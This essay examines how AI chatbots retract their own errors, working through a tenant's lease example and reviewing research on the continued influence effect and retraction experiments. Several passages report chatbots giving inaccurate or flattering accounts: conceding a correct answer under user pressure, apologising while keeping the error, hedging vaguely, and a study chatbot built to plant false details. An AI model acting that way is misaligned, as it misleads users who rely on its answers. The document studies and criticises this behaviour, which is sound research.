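# How AI systems should retract their errors: the evidence from research on corrections

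## What does it mean for an AI system to retract an error?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude sometimes give false answers. A retraction is a speaker's withdrawal of its own earlier claim, so a chatbot retracts an error when it takes back something false that it told a user. Correction is a broader term for any message, from any source, that a claim is false, often with the true information added. Psychologists who study misinformation have found that people often keep relying on a claim after its retraction, even when they remember and accept the retraction (the continued influence effect). Newspapers and scientific journals have their own rules for taking back what they published. Chatbots pose a further difficulty because they sometimes take back answers that were right.

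### The lease example

On 2 May a tenant uploads a lease to a chatbot and asks how much notice it requires. The chatbot answers 30 days. The lease requires 60. The tenant drafts a letter to the landlord giving 1 June as the leaving date, when it should be 1 July, and tells a flatmate about the move. Later in the conversation the tenant asks the chatbot to look over the letter. It might reply in any of these ways:

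- "I told you earlier that your lease requires 30 days' notice. That was wrong. It requires 60, so your leaving date should be 1 July."
- "The notice period I gave you may not be accurate, so it could be worth checking."
- "With 60 days' notice, your leaving date would be 1 July."
- "I'm so sorry for the confusion! Here is an improved version of your letter." The date in the letter is still 1 June.

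The reply that names the 30-day claim and calls it wrong is an explicit retraction. "May not be accurate" is a hedged retraction, which only casts doubt on the earlier claim. The reply that works from 60 days without mentioning that this contradicts the earlier answer is a silent replacement, and it leaves the tenant to notice the contradiction. The reply that apologizes but keeps the same date does not retract the claim.

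An AI system can retract a wrong answer without supplying the right one. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) define retraction as a model's immediate acknowledgment that its answer is wrong, whether or not it then gives a correct one. *Features as Rewards*, a 2026 paper on training models to fix their own factual errors, likewise distinguishes between maintaining a claim, retracting it without a substitute, and correcting it with one. So "I was wrong about the 30 days, and I can't make out the right figure" would still be a retraction, and it would be useful because the tenant would know not to send the letter.

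Philosophers of language treat retraction as something people do with words, like promising or ordering. Bussière-Caraes, Sbardolini and Incurvati give "I take that back" and "Scratch that" as everyday phrases speakers use to try to undo the effect of something they said earlier. Caponetto (2018), in *Undoing things with words*, distinguishes retraction, which cancels the commitments an utterance created, from amendment, which only adjusts their strength. A hedged retraction looks more like an amendment, because the chatbot still partly stands behind the 30 days. Caponetto also argues that taking words back undoes their conventional effects but not what they have already caused, so even after the clearest retraction, the letter still has the wrong date in it and the flatmate still has the wrong idea.

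According to *Actually Scratch That*, a speaker can retract only its own speech acts, so retracting involves admitting authorship. Silently replacing an error leaves out that admission. Some designers have deliberately chosen how their systems correct errors. In the system described in *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026), a very small model begins a reply at once and a larger one takes over, sometimes after a false start. By default, the larger model opens with one sentence marked "Correction:", which the designers think is best when the stakes are high. They also built a "natural recovery" mode, which acknowledges the slip more smoothly, as a fluent speaker would, and a joking mode.

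A hedge such as "may not be accurate" could be right if the upload were a blurred scan. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company asks them to express neither more nor less confidence than they have. It also considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to placate people. Because the lease in the conversation is legible, the hedged reply understates what the chatbot can know.

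### Apologies

An apology from a model is poor evidence that it has changed its answer. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) put questions to 14 language models, challenged the answers with scripted objections, and collected 32,340 replies. They recorded whether each reply contained an apology and, separately, what happened to the original claim. Of the replies that contained an apology, 59% kept the original claim, compared with 68% of those that didn't.

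Most of those models were probably right to hold firm, at least on questions of fact, where about 96% of the first answers were correct. But Alnasser and colleagues worry that users may mistake an apology for a correction and accept an answer that the model never reconsidered. Their conversations were simulated, so they didn't test this with real users. That mistake would be expensive for the tenant with the 1 June letter.

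Their coding also showed that softening a claim is hard to distinguish from keeping it. Two expert annotators sorted the same 100 replies by whether they maintained, softened, dropped or replaced a claim, and agreed on 69% of them. The annotators were trained and had a written codebook, so a tenant skimming a reply on a phone is unlikely to do better.

A model can also accept a correction in words but carry the error into its work. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, gave two Gemini 2.5 models ambiguous requests, clarified them a turn later, and checked the final product for traces of the abandoned reading. In one illustration, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", the assistant assumes a board meeting, and the user explains that the memo is for an engineering postmortem. The assistant acknowledges this and adds the root causes, but the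 memo still reads as if it were partly written for a board. There were about twice as many such traces in coding tasks as in writing tasks, because an early assumption in code becomes part of its structure. The study tested 2025 models, and the errors were misread requests rather than false statements, but an assistant that apologizes for a wrong date and leaves it in the letter fails in the same way.

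Chatbots have apologised for things that never happened. In an exchange reported in AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a user reproached ChatGPT for urging a startup to hire a giraffe as its chief executive. ChatGPT apologised, although it had given no such advice.

### When the first answer was right

Now suppose the chatbot correctly answers 60 days. The tenant, who wants to move out by 1 June, insists that the answer is 30 and gives no reason. The chatbot replies: "You're right, and I apologise. I said 60 days, but that was wrong. Your lease requires 30."

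This reply is a sycophantic concession, because the chatbot takes back its claim when the user objects, without any new reason to think it false. Read on its own, the reply looks like an explicit retraction, since it names the earlier claim, says that it was wrong and supplies a replacement. Sycophancy is the wider tendency to say what the user wants to hear at the expense of accuracy. Alnasser and colleagues illustrate it with a model that correctly names London as the capital of the UK, is told that this is completely false, and switches to Edinburgh. Changing from one committed answer to another after a challenge is called a flip. If the chatbot had instead replied "notice periods vary, so ask your landlord", it would have abandoned its answer without flipping. Researchers should count the two separately.

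In an honest retraction, the chatbot takes a claim back because there is reason to think it false. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models behave over longer conversations, sets two rules for when a model should change its position. The first is that it should not abandon a supported position because the user insists, is distressed or appeals to status. The second is that it should change its position in response to new facts or reasoning, so a model that ignores good evidence from the user breaks this rule. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions for sycophancy: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a protest; the model shifts towards it; and the shift makes the answer epistemically worse, for instance by dropping a needed correction. A model that revises its view on better evidence meets the first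 two conditions but not the third. The paper adds that a hedge can also be sycophantic when it replaces a correction.

Two facts about any challenged answer, then, are whether it was true and whether the chatbot kept it.

| | The chatbot keeps its claim | The chatbot withdraws its claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** (60 days) | The tenant still has the right figure, perhaps unwillingly | The tenant now has the wrong figure, with the chatbot's endorsement |
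| **The claim is false** (30 days) | The error stands, and the letter goes out with 1 June in it | The tenant has a chance to fix the letter |

Many tests cover only part of this grid. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists all four combinations of right and wrong answers before and after a challenge, but counts only the change from right to wrong as sycophancy. It uses 1,000 questions that every tested model had first answered correctly, so it never covers the bottom row, where the first answer is wrong. It also instructs the models to give only an answer, so they can't hedge or explain. SycEval, an earlier test, counts changes from wrong to right as "progressive" sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues object that this groups justified updates with giving in.

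The objection is fair, but the grid can't settle it because it leaves out the reasons for a change. A chatbot can withdraw a false claim for a bad reason. Suppose it has told the tenant 30 days, the tenant writes "that can't be right" without having looked at the lease, and the chatbot switches to 60 just because of the complaint. The tenant gets the right date by luck. A chatbot can also withdraw a true claim for a good reason. If the tenant produces a signed amendment cutting the notice period to 30 days, and the amendment later turns out to be void, the chatbot was wrong to give up 60 but had good grounds for doing so. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge whether a change of answer is warranted by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer proves correct.

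The judgement is harder because a user's word is sometimes good evidence. If the tenant had never uploaded the lease and was reading from a paper copy, "it's 30" would be the best information in the conversation, and the chatbot should probably accept it. If the chatbot has the text, it should respond to the same remark by rechecking the clause, and then give the remark little further weight.

Motive is a less useful test of whether a concession is sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues told four frontier models either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would, and a user's false belief distorted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. Such models may give the user's assertion too much weight as evidence rather than seek approval. The effect on the tenant is the same either way, so a sycophantic concession is defined by the lack of a reason for it,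 not by a wish to please.

### What the chatbot has to work with

The language model behind a chatbot generates each reply from the text of the conversation so far. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, explains that a program normally sends the model the full history with every request, and that the model need not have written the earlier "assistant" messages. The 30-day claim therefore reaches the model as a line in a transcript. This probably helps to explain the giraffe example, because a user's accusation is also a line in the transcript, and the model can answer it with a fitting apology without any record of the offence.

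These models first learn to predict text, then to imitate example replies, and then, usually, to favour the kinds of reply that people preferred in comparisons. People often like agreement, so researchers commonly blame that last stage for sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models at every stage and found that before any training on preferences, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Human ratings may add to the problem, but they don't fully explain it.

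A chatbot also usually can't access copies of what it said. The letter is in the tenant's files, and the flatmate was never part of the conversation.

A newspaper that misprints a notice period prints the correction for everyone, some time later, and can't tell which readers saw the mistake or acted on it. The chatbot has one reader, who is still present, so it can reply within seconds and ask whether the letter has gone out. But the exchange is private, so no editor or rival publication will catch the error, and no public notice will reach the flatmate. The reader can also argue back while the chatbot is making the correction, and such arguments can put pressure on it to give up a true answer. The chatbot also has to judge whether it misread the lease itself, whereas a fact-checker judges someone else's story.

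### How to judge a retraction

Two things matter in judging how a chatbot takes back an error. One is what the user believes and does afterwards. In the tenant's case, this means whether the tenant now thinks the period is 60 days, changes the date in the letter from 1 June to 1 July, and tells the flatmate. A well-worded retraction has still failed if the tenant doesn't change the date.

The other is whether the user's reliance on the system fits its reliability. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. In their account, trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, and people may rely on a system they don't much trust. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act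 accordingly.

By a simpler measure, one of several that *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists, reliance is excessive when people accept a system's advice more often than the system is right. On its own, this measure doesn't show whether people accept the right answers. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 questions about leases right, and a tenant accepts 90 of its answers, picked at random. The rates match, but on average the tenant has accepted nine of the ten wrong answers and rejected nine of the right ones. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* therefore also lists a comparison of how often people accept incorrect and correct suggestions. Anthropic's constitution applies a similar standard to trust, saying that depending on a source is healthy if the source is reliable and the trust depends on that reliability.

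A retraction tells the user which answer was bad, but it can also make them doubt correct answers. A chatbot that apologizes too much for getting a notice period wrong may get the tenant's letter fixed but leave the tenant so wary that they ignore its next answer, a correct one about the deposit. If the chatbot instead concedes only because the tenant objected, and the tenant happens to be right, the letter ends up with the right date, but the tenant learns to assume that any answer they object to is wrong.

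## Why does a retracted claim keep influencing people?

When the chatbot writes "That was wrong. It requires 60", the tenant will probably believe it but may still plan around 30 days. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. They have studied it since the late 1980s, mostly by asking volunteers to read an invented news report and then answer questions about it.

### The warehouse fire

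The best-known report describes the investigation of a warehouse fire. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow used it in a 1988 experiment, which Johnson and Seifert (1992) adapted in *Memory and Discredited Information*. Johnson and Seifert gave 64 students a booklet of 13 short messages, one to a page, and told them not to turn back. In the fifth message, two of the three groups read that a storage closet contained cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. Both groups later read a correction stating that the closet had been empty before the fire. One group read it on the next page, and the other read it in message 12. The control group read from the start that the closet was empty and never read about any paint or gas.

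The students then wrote down what they remembered and spent ten minutes on an unrelated task. Next, they answered ten factual questions and ten that required inference, such as "What could have caused the explosions?" Finally, they answered two questions about whether they had noticed a correction or contradiction. A scorer who didn't know which booklet each student had read counted how often the students mentioned the paint and gas as if these had been there, and how many of their inferences were consistent with careless storage.

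| | Correction on the next page | Correction in message 12 | Never read about paint or gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average references to the paint and gas | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Average inferences of negligence | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Students who recalled the correction | 90.9% | 100% | n/a |

Almost every student recalled the correction, and the pattern held when Johnson and Seifert left out the few who didn't. Even so, the students who had read about the paint and gas mentioned them about three times as often as the control group. (The control group's score isn't zero, probably because anyone trying to explain explosions in a warehouse may think of gas.)

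The timing of the correction made no detectable difference. This is discouraging because chatbots, unlike newspapers, can correct an error within seconds. A quick retraction can still stop the tenant from posting the letter, but on this evidence it doesn't make the 30 days any easier to disregard. With only about 20 students in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

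Johnson and Seifert published a fuller set of experiments in 1994, in the paper that introduced the term "continued influence effect". Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek repeated one of them online with 44 French speakers in *I know It's false* (2023). For each of six inference questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers, one of which relied on the paint and gas. Those who had read the claim and its correction gave that answer an average of 21.7 points out of 60. Those who had never read the claim gave it 15.8, close to the 15 it would get if points were spread evenly. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the 1.52 in the original experiment. With so few participants, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3, but Laurent and colleagues point out that small effects are usual in this field.

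Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) explain in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* that, in most studies, people who have read a retraction cite the false claim less than people who read only the claim, but more than people who never saw it. Sometimes the retraction makes no measurable difference. Some of the remaining reliance may be reasonable, since a retraction can itself be mistaken.

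### Is the correction itself to blame?

The usual control group is flawed because its members never read the words "paint" and "gas", whereas everyone else reads them twice, once in the claim and once in the correction. Connor Desai and Reimers therefore added a group that read only the correction, which mentioned the reported paint and gas but said the closet had been empty. This group brought up the paint and gas as often as people who had read both the claim and the correction.

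Connor Desai (2018), in *(Dis)continuing the continued influence effect of misinformation*, concludes that people cite misinformation even when they read it only in a correction. Laurent and colleagues doubt this because readers may have thought of paint and gas unprompted, and the lack of a difference could mean that the correction had removed the original claim's influence. They also note that Connor Desai and Reimers kept each message on the screen for at least ten seconds, which may have led people to read the correction more carefully than usual.

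Either way, experimenters who use the standard control group may be mistaking some of the correction's influence for persistence of the original claim. This matters less for the tenant, who has already read "30 days" and written a letter based on it, so one more mention adds little. It would matter more for someone who never saw the first answer, such as a parent who gets only the retraction forwarded by the tenant.

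Connor Desai goes further and calls the continued influence effect a tenuous claim that rests on a small set of unrepresentative scenarios. In her experiments, the effect appeared in some scenarios and not in others. Her view seems too pessimistic about whether the effect exists, since many laboratories have found it with different materials. But her criticism is a good reason not to apply a number from the warehouse fire scenario to leases.

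### Two explanations

One explanation is that readers build a mental picture of an event, which psychologists call a situation model, from what the text says and what they infer from it. In the warehouse story, they soon connect the paint and gas to the explosions, the fumes, the owner's carelessness and the insurance claim. The correction removes the paint and gas, which linked these details, and leaves the fire without a cause. Readers may find this uncomfortable and keep the old picture, or revise it only in part. On this view, the problem occurs when people take in the correction.

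A retracted claim tends to keep more influence when it supplied the main cause of an event, and less when the correction offers another cause. The tenant may therefore be less affected, because the correction replaces "30 days" with "60 days". If the chatbot could only say "I was wrong about the 30 days, and I can't make out the right figure", the tenant might go back to relying on 30 because they had no other number to use.

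The other explanation is that the problem arises later, when people answer a question or make a decision. According to Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2022) in *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction*, the claim and the correction both stay in memory and compete. A familiar claim comes to mind automatically, while recalling that somebody withdrew it takes effort. This could explain why students who remembered the correction when asked about it failed to use it when asked about the explosions, because that question reminded them of gas instead.

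In support of this view, Ecker and colleagues cite studies in which the effect was larger when people had encountered the false claim more often, were older, or were tested after a longer delay. They also report that corrected misinformation can still affect more than questionnaire answers, including how much people will pay for a product. So a tenant might state the right notice period if asked, but still book a van for 1 June a week later.

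The two explanations can both be true, and much of the evidence fits either. Johnson and Seifert wanted to learn whether the effect comes from inferences that people make before the correction and then fail to correct. If it did, the students who read the correction on the next page should have shown less of the effect, since they had little time to infer anything, but they showed just as much. People evidently keep using the withdrawn claim after reading that it is false, but this could happen while they read the rest of the story or when they answer the questions.

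Research on working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information for a short time, hasn't settled the matter either. If people struggle to fit a correction into their picture of events, those with more working memory should handle corrections better. Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, note that some studies have found this and others haven't. They tracked the eye movements of 74 students and found that they put more effort into reading when a text contradicted the cause it had given earlier. So inattention is probably not the main problem, at least among students in a laboratory.

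### A direct test

Until recently, nobody had measured the situation model directly in these experiments, and researchers inferred it from the answers people gave at the end. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, set out to measure it during the experiment. Their 435 participants, aged 18 to 32 and recruited from the UK, read about a waterworks that had shut down because of dead fish in a river. In the story, one man blamed a pharmaceutical company for illegally dumping toxic waste. Later, another man said there was no evidence for this and that the company's factory complied with all standards.

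Hey and colleagues varied three things, which made eight groups. The man who made the accusation was either a credible journalist or an unreliable blogger, and so was the man who retracted it. The third difference was when participants read a short description of each man, which included an occasion when he had reported something truthful or misleading. The early-disclosure groups read each description just before the man's statement. The late-disclosure groups at first saw only his name, and learned who he was after his statement, once they had answered questions about the situation.

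Those nine questions measured the situation model. They covered topics such as the health risk of drinking the water and the possible legal consequences, and people could answer them without mentioning the company. Participants answered them once after the accusation and again after the retraction. They then spent 45 minutes on other tasks before rating how much they agreed with six statements such as "The riverside pharmaceutical company should take responsibility for the incident".

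The late-disclosure groups help distinguish between two explanations of the effect. By the final test, everyone had known for at least 45 minutes which sources were credible. If the effect arose only when people retrieved the claim and the retraction, they could have taken credibility into account during the test, regardless of when they had learned of it. If it arose when they formed and revised their picture of events, credibility should matter only to those who knew about it at that stage.

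The source's credibility mattered only in the early-disclosure groups. In those groups, an accusation from the credible journalist had more influence at the end than one from the blogger, and a retraction from the journalist reduced that influence more than one from the blogger. The two effects were similar in size, at 0.35 and −0.32 on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 or −1 means a perfect relationship. In the late-disclosure groups, the effects were 0.03 and −0.05, neither distinguishable from zero. In all groups, the more of the accusation a participant's situation model still contained after the retraction, the more the participant agreed with the accusation at the end.

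This is good but not conclusive evidence that retrieval alone can't explain the effect. Hey and colleagues concede that participants in the late-disclosure groups may have forgotten which source was which. Participants rated the sources as intended, but the descriptions were on the screen again at the time, so the ratings are weak evidence of what they remembered. The questions about the situation and the final statements also overlap in content, so responses to them would correlate somewhat on any theory.

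Three findings didn't fit the updating explanation, or at least went beyond it:

- The credibility of the man who retracted the accusation affected the final answers mostly by some other route. Only about a quarter of its effect ran through the situation model as Hey and colleagues had measured it. Participants may have separately remembered that a reliable person had cleared the company.
- In the early-disclosure groups, the situation model from before the retraction predicted the final answers about as well as the one from after it. The retraction seems to have led people to form a second version of events without erasing the first.
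- In the late-disclosure groups, the earlier model predicted neither the later one nor the final answers. Hey and colleagues suggest that knowing the sources early may have helped people to revise their picture in an orderly way, but they are openly speculating.

The second of these is the most worrying for the tenant. It suggests that someone can understand the new answer and still remember the old plan, including its date and arrangements, and could act on it when something brings it to mind.

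When a chatbot retracts its own error, the error and the retraction come from the same source. If the results carry over, trusting the chatbot more would make its errors more influential and its retractions more effective, to about the same degree, so trust alone wouldn't make errors easier to undo. However, nobody in the experiment retracted their own statement, and admitting an error may change how credible a speaker seems.

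In the timing study, participants who knew only the accuser's name relied on his claim about as much as those who knew he was a credible journalist. A tenant who doesn't know how well the chatbot reads leases will probably rely on its answer of "30 days" about as much as if they knew it read them well. Learning afterwards that it often misreads them may come too late to help much.

### What people infer from the claim

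van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, looked at the difference between believing a false claim and believing what seems to follow from it. In a preregistered experiment (one whose plan the researchers had fixed in advance), 263 American adults read a news article about an invented case of fraud, and half of them then read a correction. The researchers asked whether participants believed the claim and also what they thought of the person it concerned: what sort of character he or she had, and how he or she was likely to behave. A second preregistered experiment, with 429 Dutch adults, added overall evaluations of the person and tried several formats of correction.

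In both experiments, corrections reversed belief in the claim more easily than the beliefs people had inferred from it, whatever the correction's format. Van Huijstee and colleagues suggest that a correction often doesn't logically address the inferences. Learning that someone did not commit a particular fraud gives a reader no positive reason to think the person honest, so the reader can keep a bad impression of them without contradicting the correction.

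The tenant has inferred things too. They used "30 days" to work out a leaving date of 1 June, and may then have booked a van, put down a deposit on a new flat and assumed that they owe no rent for June. "It requires 60" corrects only the notice period. The leaving date is easier to correct than an impression of someone's character, because the tenant can recalculate it, but they have to think of doing so. The chatbot therefore has a good reason to add "so your leaving date should be 1 July", as the explicit retraction in the lease example does. The van booking and the assumption about rent also depend on the leaving date, and the chatbot may not know about them.

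Impressions of people don't always survive a retraction, though. *Did he or didn't he* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with about 300 Americans in each. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, most of them mundane, such as that he likes to sing in the car. One statement accused him of something bad, and another fitted the accusation without proving it. In the first experiment, the accusation was that John had an affair with his best friend's wife, and the other statement was that he and his own wife saw a marriage therapist. Some participants later read a retraction saying that John did not have the affair.

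In the first experiment, people who read the retraction liked John about as much as a control group that had never read the accusation. The same happened in the third, where he was accused of cutting down his neighbours' chestnut tree. In the second, where he was accused of kicking his dog in the head, the retracted accusation still slightly affected how much people liked him and what they inferred about him. When Mickelberg and colleagues pooled the three experiments, they could neither show a lasting influence nor rule one out. They think any true effect on impressions may be so small that experiments of the usual size will often miss it.

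These results conflict with the fraud experiments less than they seem to. Mickelberg and colleagues tested whether a retracted accusation still had any effect compared with never having read it, while van Huijstee and colleagues tested whether a correction worked better on the claim than on the inferences drawn from it. The fraud was also the subject of a whole news article, while John's affair was one line among 27. Other studies that Mickelberg and colleagues review suggest that a retracted claim keeps more of its influence when it fits something people already think. For instance, a mistaken diagnosis of mental illness still affected judgements of a patient after its retraction, perhaps because it matched an existing stigma. By the same reasoning, a retracted "30 days" may keep more influence on a tenant whose last three leases all required 30, or who badly wants to be out by 1 June.

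### False details from a chatbot

Almost all of this research concerns people reading a text on their own. Chatbot users ask questions, add details and get replies tailored to what they say, and some evidence suggests that this makes them more likely to retain false details. In *Slip Through the Chat*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology experiment by Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), 180 people read an article. One group did nothing further. Each of the other four groups either read a summary of the article or discussed it with a chatbot, and the summary or chatbot was either honest or misleading.

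The misleading summary led people to remember things that the article hadn't said, and the misleading chatbot did so at a significantly higher rate. Pataranutaporn and colleagues built their chatbot to insert false details on purpose, as a malicious one might, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary errors have this effect. But a user who trusts the chatbot can't tell a planted detail from an honest mistake, and there is no obvious reason an honest mistake would be easier to forget.

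An earlier experiment may explain the difference. In an example from *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), a chatbot questioned a witness about a robbery and suggested that the robbers had come by car, though they had walked. When the witness accepted this, the chatbot confirmed the answer, repeated it and explained why it was significant. The researchers think that such immediate feedback may strengthen the false memory.

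Neither experiment tested what happens when the chatbot retracts the detail, but an ordinary, helpful conversation about a lease could easily follow the same pattern. The chatbot says 30 days, the tenant asks whether that means 1 June, and the chatbot says yes, suggests a date for the movers and drafts the letter. By the time either of them notices the mistake, the tenant has seen it several times and helped build on it, and the chatbot has agreed at each step.

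## How much less do people learn from a retraction than from new evidence?

Someone who still half believes a claim after hearing that it is false may be reasoning correctly. Suppose a lease requires either 30 or 60 days' notice, and a tenant who hasn't read it thinks the two equally likely. A letting agent who is right nine times in ten says 30, so the tenant's odds on 30 days go from 1:1 to 9:1, or 90%. Then a flatmate who is right seven times in ten says the agent is wrong. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the tenant should multiply the odds by how likely the new evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how likely it is if the claim is false. The flatmate would contradict a true claim three times in ten and a false one seven times in ten, so the tenant should multiply 9:1 by 3/7, which gives 27:7, or about 79%. A tenant who returned to 50% would be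 overreacting, because the two opinions cancel out only if the flatmate is as reliable as the agent.

### When is it reasonable to keep believing?

That sum treats the agent and the flatmate as independent, which doesn't work for a speaker that takes back its own claim. Madsen, Desai and Pilditch (2019), in *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*, modelled both cases. They gave 101 people four invented news reports, including one in which a police officer blamed a road accident on the driver. Some participants later read a retraction from the same source, and others read one from a different source. The researchers also asked participants how reliable the sources were, and how likely a reliable or an unreliable source would be to report something false. They put the average answers into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities used to calculate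 how strongly someone should believe a claim under a given set of assumptions.

In the model, belief in the claim stayed above its starting level after the retraction, even when the claim and retraction came from the same source. The source's estimated reliability fell instead, because a source that contradicts itself could be wrong the second time. A tenant whose chatbot says 30 days and then 60 could reasonably keep some belief in 30 until they see the clause.

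The participants were inconsistent. They went on agreeing with statements that relied on the retracted claim, which is the usual continued influence effect. But when asked directly how probable the claim was, they gave lower figures than the model's, so by that measure they had given up too much belief. The model's starting beliefs are uncertain, because Madsen and colleagues worked them out backwards from another group's answers. *The rational continued influence of misinformation* (Desai, Madsen and Pilditch, 2020) also reports that many participants accepted assumptions under which continued influence is rational, but very few could carry out the update those assumptions require. A lingering belief may therefore be defensible even if the person holding it didn't reach it by that reasoning.

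Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado (2025), in *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*, calculated a separate Bayesian prediction for each of 200 American participants, who read that a prosecutor had accused a politician of taking a bribe and later that a second prosecutor denied it. Their belief in the bribe rose after the accusation and fell back to about its starting level after the denial, whether or not they shared the politician's party. Their updates broadly matched the Bayesian predictions but were more cautious. But the accusation had raised belief by only about eight percentage points, so any lingering influence would have been small and hard to detect.

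All these benchmarks depend on participants' estimates of how reliable police officers and prosecutors are, and nobody can check those estimates. A fairer test needs a case in which the correct belief can be calculated.

### The truth ball and the noise balls

In *Retractions*, the economists Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2026) adapted a standard laboratory task. A computer puts five balls in a box. One is the truth ball, which is equally likely to be yellow or blue. The other four are noise balls, two of each colour. The computer draws one ball at a time, shows participants its colour but not whether it is the truth ball, and returns it to the box. After every draw, participants estimate the probability that the truth ball is yellow.

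After the first two draws, the computer sometimes picks an earlier draw at random instead of making a new one, and reveals whether it was the truth ball or a noise ball. The round ends if it was the truth ball. Gonçalves and colleagues call the announcement that a draw was noise a retraction.

| Balls in the box | If the truth ball is yellow | If the truth ball is blue |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow, of either kind | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
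| Yellow noise balls | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Blue, of either kind | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

A yellow draw is one and a half times as likely if the truth ball is yellow as if it is blue, so it raises the odds on yellow from 1:1 to 3:2, and belief from 50% to 60%. If the computer then reveals that the draw was a noise ball, belief should return to 50%, because a yellow noise ball is equally likely whichever color the truth ball is. The retraction divides the odds by 3/2. A blue draw in place of the retraction would also divide them by 3/2, because it is two-thirds as likely if the truth ball is yellow as if it is blue.

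The same reasoning works for any even number n of noise balls, half yellow and half blue. The box holds n/2 + 1 yellow balls if the truth ball is yellow and n/2 if it is blue, so a yellow draw multiplies the odds on yellow by (n + 2)/n. Retracting that draw, or drawing a blue ball, divides the odds by the same factor. With 98 noise balls the factor would be 100/98, so a single draw would hardly change the odds.

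This holds only because the computer chooses at random which draw to check. Suppose two yellow draws have raised belief in yellow to 69%, and someone who knows which draws were noise always exposes one if there is one. If that person exposes the first draw, belief in yellow should fall only to 67%, compared with 60% after a random check, because the person may have passed over the second draw for being the truth ball. An observer who overlooked this would mistake the 67% for continued influence of the retracted draw. Retractions outside the laboratory are usually like this, since newspapers announce their errors but not the stories they checked and found correct.

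The test also works for people who are bad at probability. Someone who overreacts or underreacts to every draw should still respond the same way to a retracted yellow as to a new blue. Gonçalves and colleagues prove this for anyone whose stated belief is a consistent distortion of the correct one. If people respond less to the retraction, a general tendency to underreact can't be the reason.

### What people did

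In the main version of the experiment, 366 U.S. residents played 32 rounds each. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of a $6 bonus. A new draw moved their belief by 7.4 percentage points on average, and an equivalent retraction moved it by 3.7 points less, about half as far. After a retraction, belief was still 3.2 points from where it stood when people had never seen the retracted draw.

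The further a belief is from 50%, the fewer percentage points a given piece of evidence moves it, so the researchers also measured changes in the logarithm of the odds, which each draw should change by the same amount from any starting point. If the correct change is 1, a new draw produced a change of 1.08 and a retraction produced about 0.48. By this measure, people learned about 55% less from retractions than from new draws.

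The first version, *Learning versus Unlearning* (2021), put the shortfall at one-third. A new draw moved belief by 7.6 points and a retraction by 2.6 points less, so the change was in the estimate for retractions. A draft from June 2024 already has the same figures as the published paper. By then Gonçalves and colleagues had repeated the experiment on a second recruitment site, but the two sites gave very similar results, so the new participants probably don't explain the change. A likelier cause is the method. The one-third figure came from changes in belief between one answer and the next, while the published figure comes from comparing the beliefs themselves after matching sequences of draws. A similar comparison in the 2021 paper gave a shortfall of 3.2 points, much nearer the published figure. Half is the better estimate because it rests on more data, but it evidently depends somewhat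 on the method of comparison.

The shortfall of half is also an average. It was largest when a retraction should have made people surer of something they already leaned towards, as when someone fairly confident of yellow learns that a blue draw was noise. It was smaller when the retraction counted against a person's current view. A retraction would count against the current view of the tenant who believes "30 days", so half may overstate the shortfall for them.

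The effect persisted in several checks. It was just as large in the second half of the experiment, when nearly everyone had already seen a retraction, and no smaller among people who had answered every comprehension question correctly at the first attempt. It was also unchanged in a group who stated their beliefs only at the end of each round, and so hadn't committed to an answer before the retraction. But typing in a number is a small commitment compared with writing to a landlord. Another 164 people saw an extra message with each retraction, explaining that a noise ball gives no information about the truth ball and that "you should ignore that you have seen it". They did not do significantly better. So telling users to disregard a chatbot's last answer probably won't help much.

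### Why a retraction is harder to use

A blue draw is evidence about the truth ball by itself. The retraction "Your second draw was noise" is informative only when combined with the draw it cancels, so someone who doesn't know what colour that draw was can't learn anything from it. Using the retraction therefore takes an extra step of reasoning, and Gonçalves and colleagues think this is why people learn less from retractions.

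They looked for three signs of difficulty. After a retraction, people's answers were on average 1.1 points further from the correct ones than after an equivalent new draw. People also took nearly 10% longer to answer, which is less than a second on an average of 8.8 seconds, and the same person's answers to equivalent problems varied over a third more. The loss of accuracy is weak evidence for the explanation, because people who adjust their answers too little will usually be less accurate whatever the cause. The slower and more variable answers are better evidence, because stubbornness alone wouldn't obviously produce them. The researchers preregistered their prediction that retractions would be less effective, but they added the full hypothesis about complexity later, after feedback on the paper.

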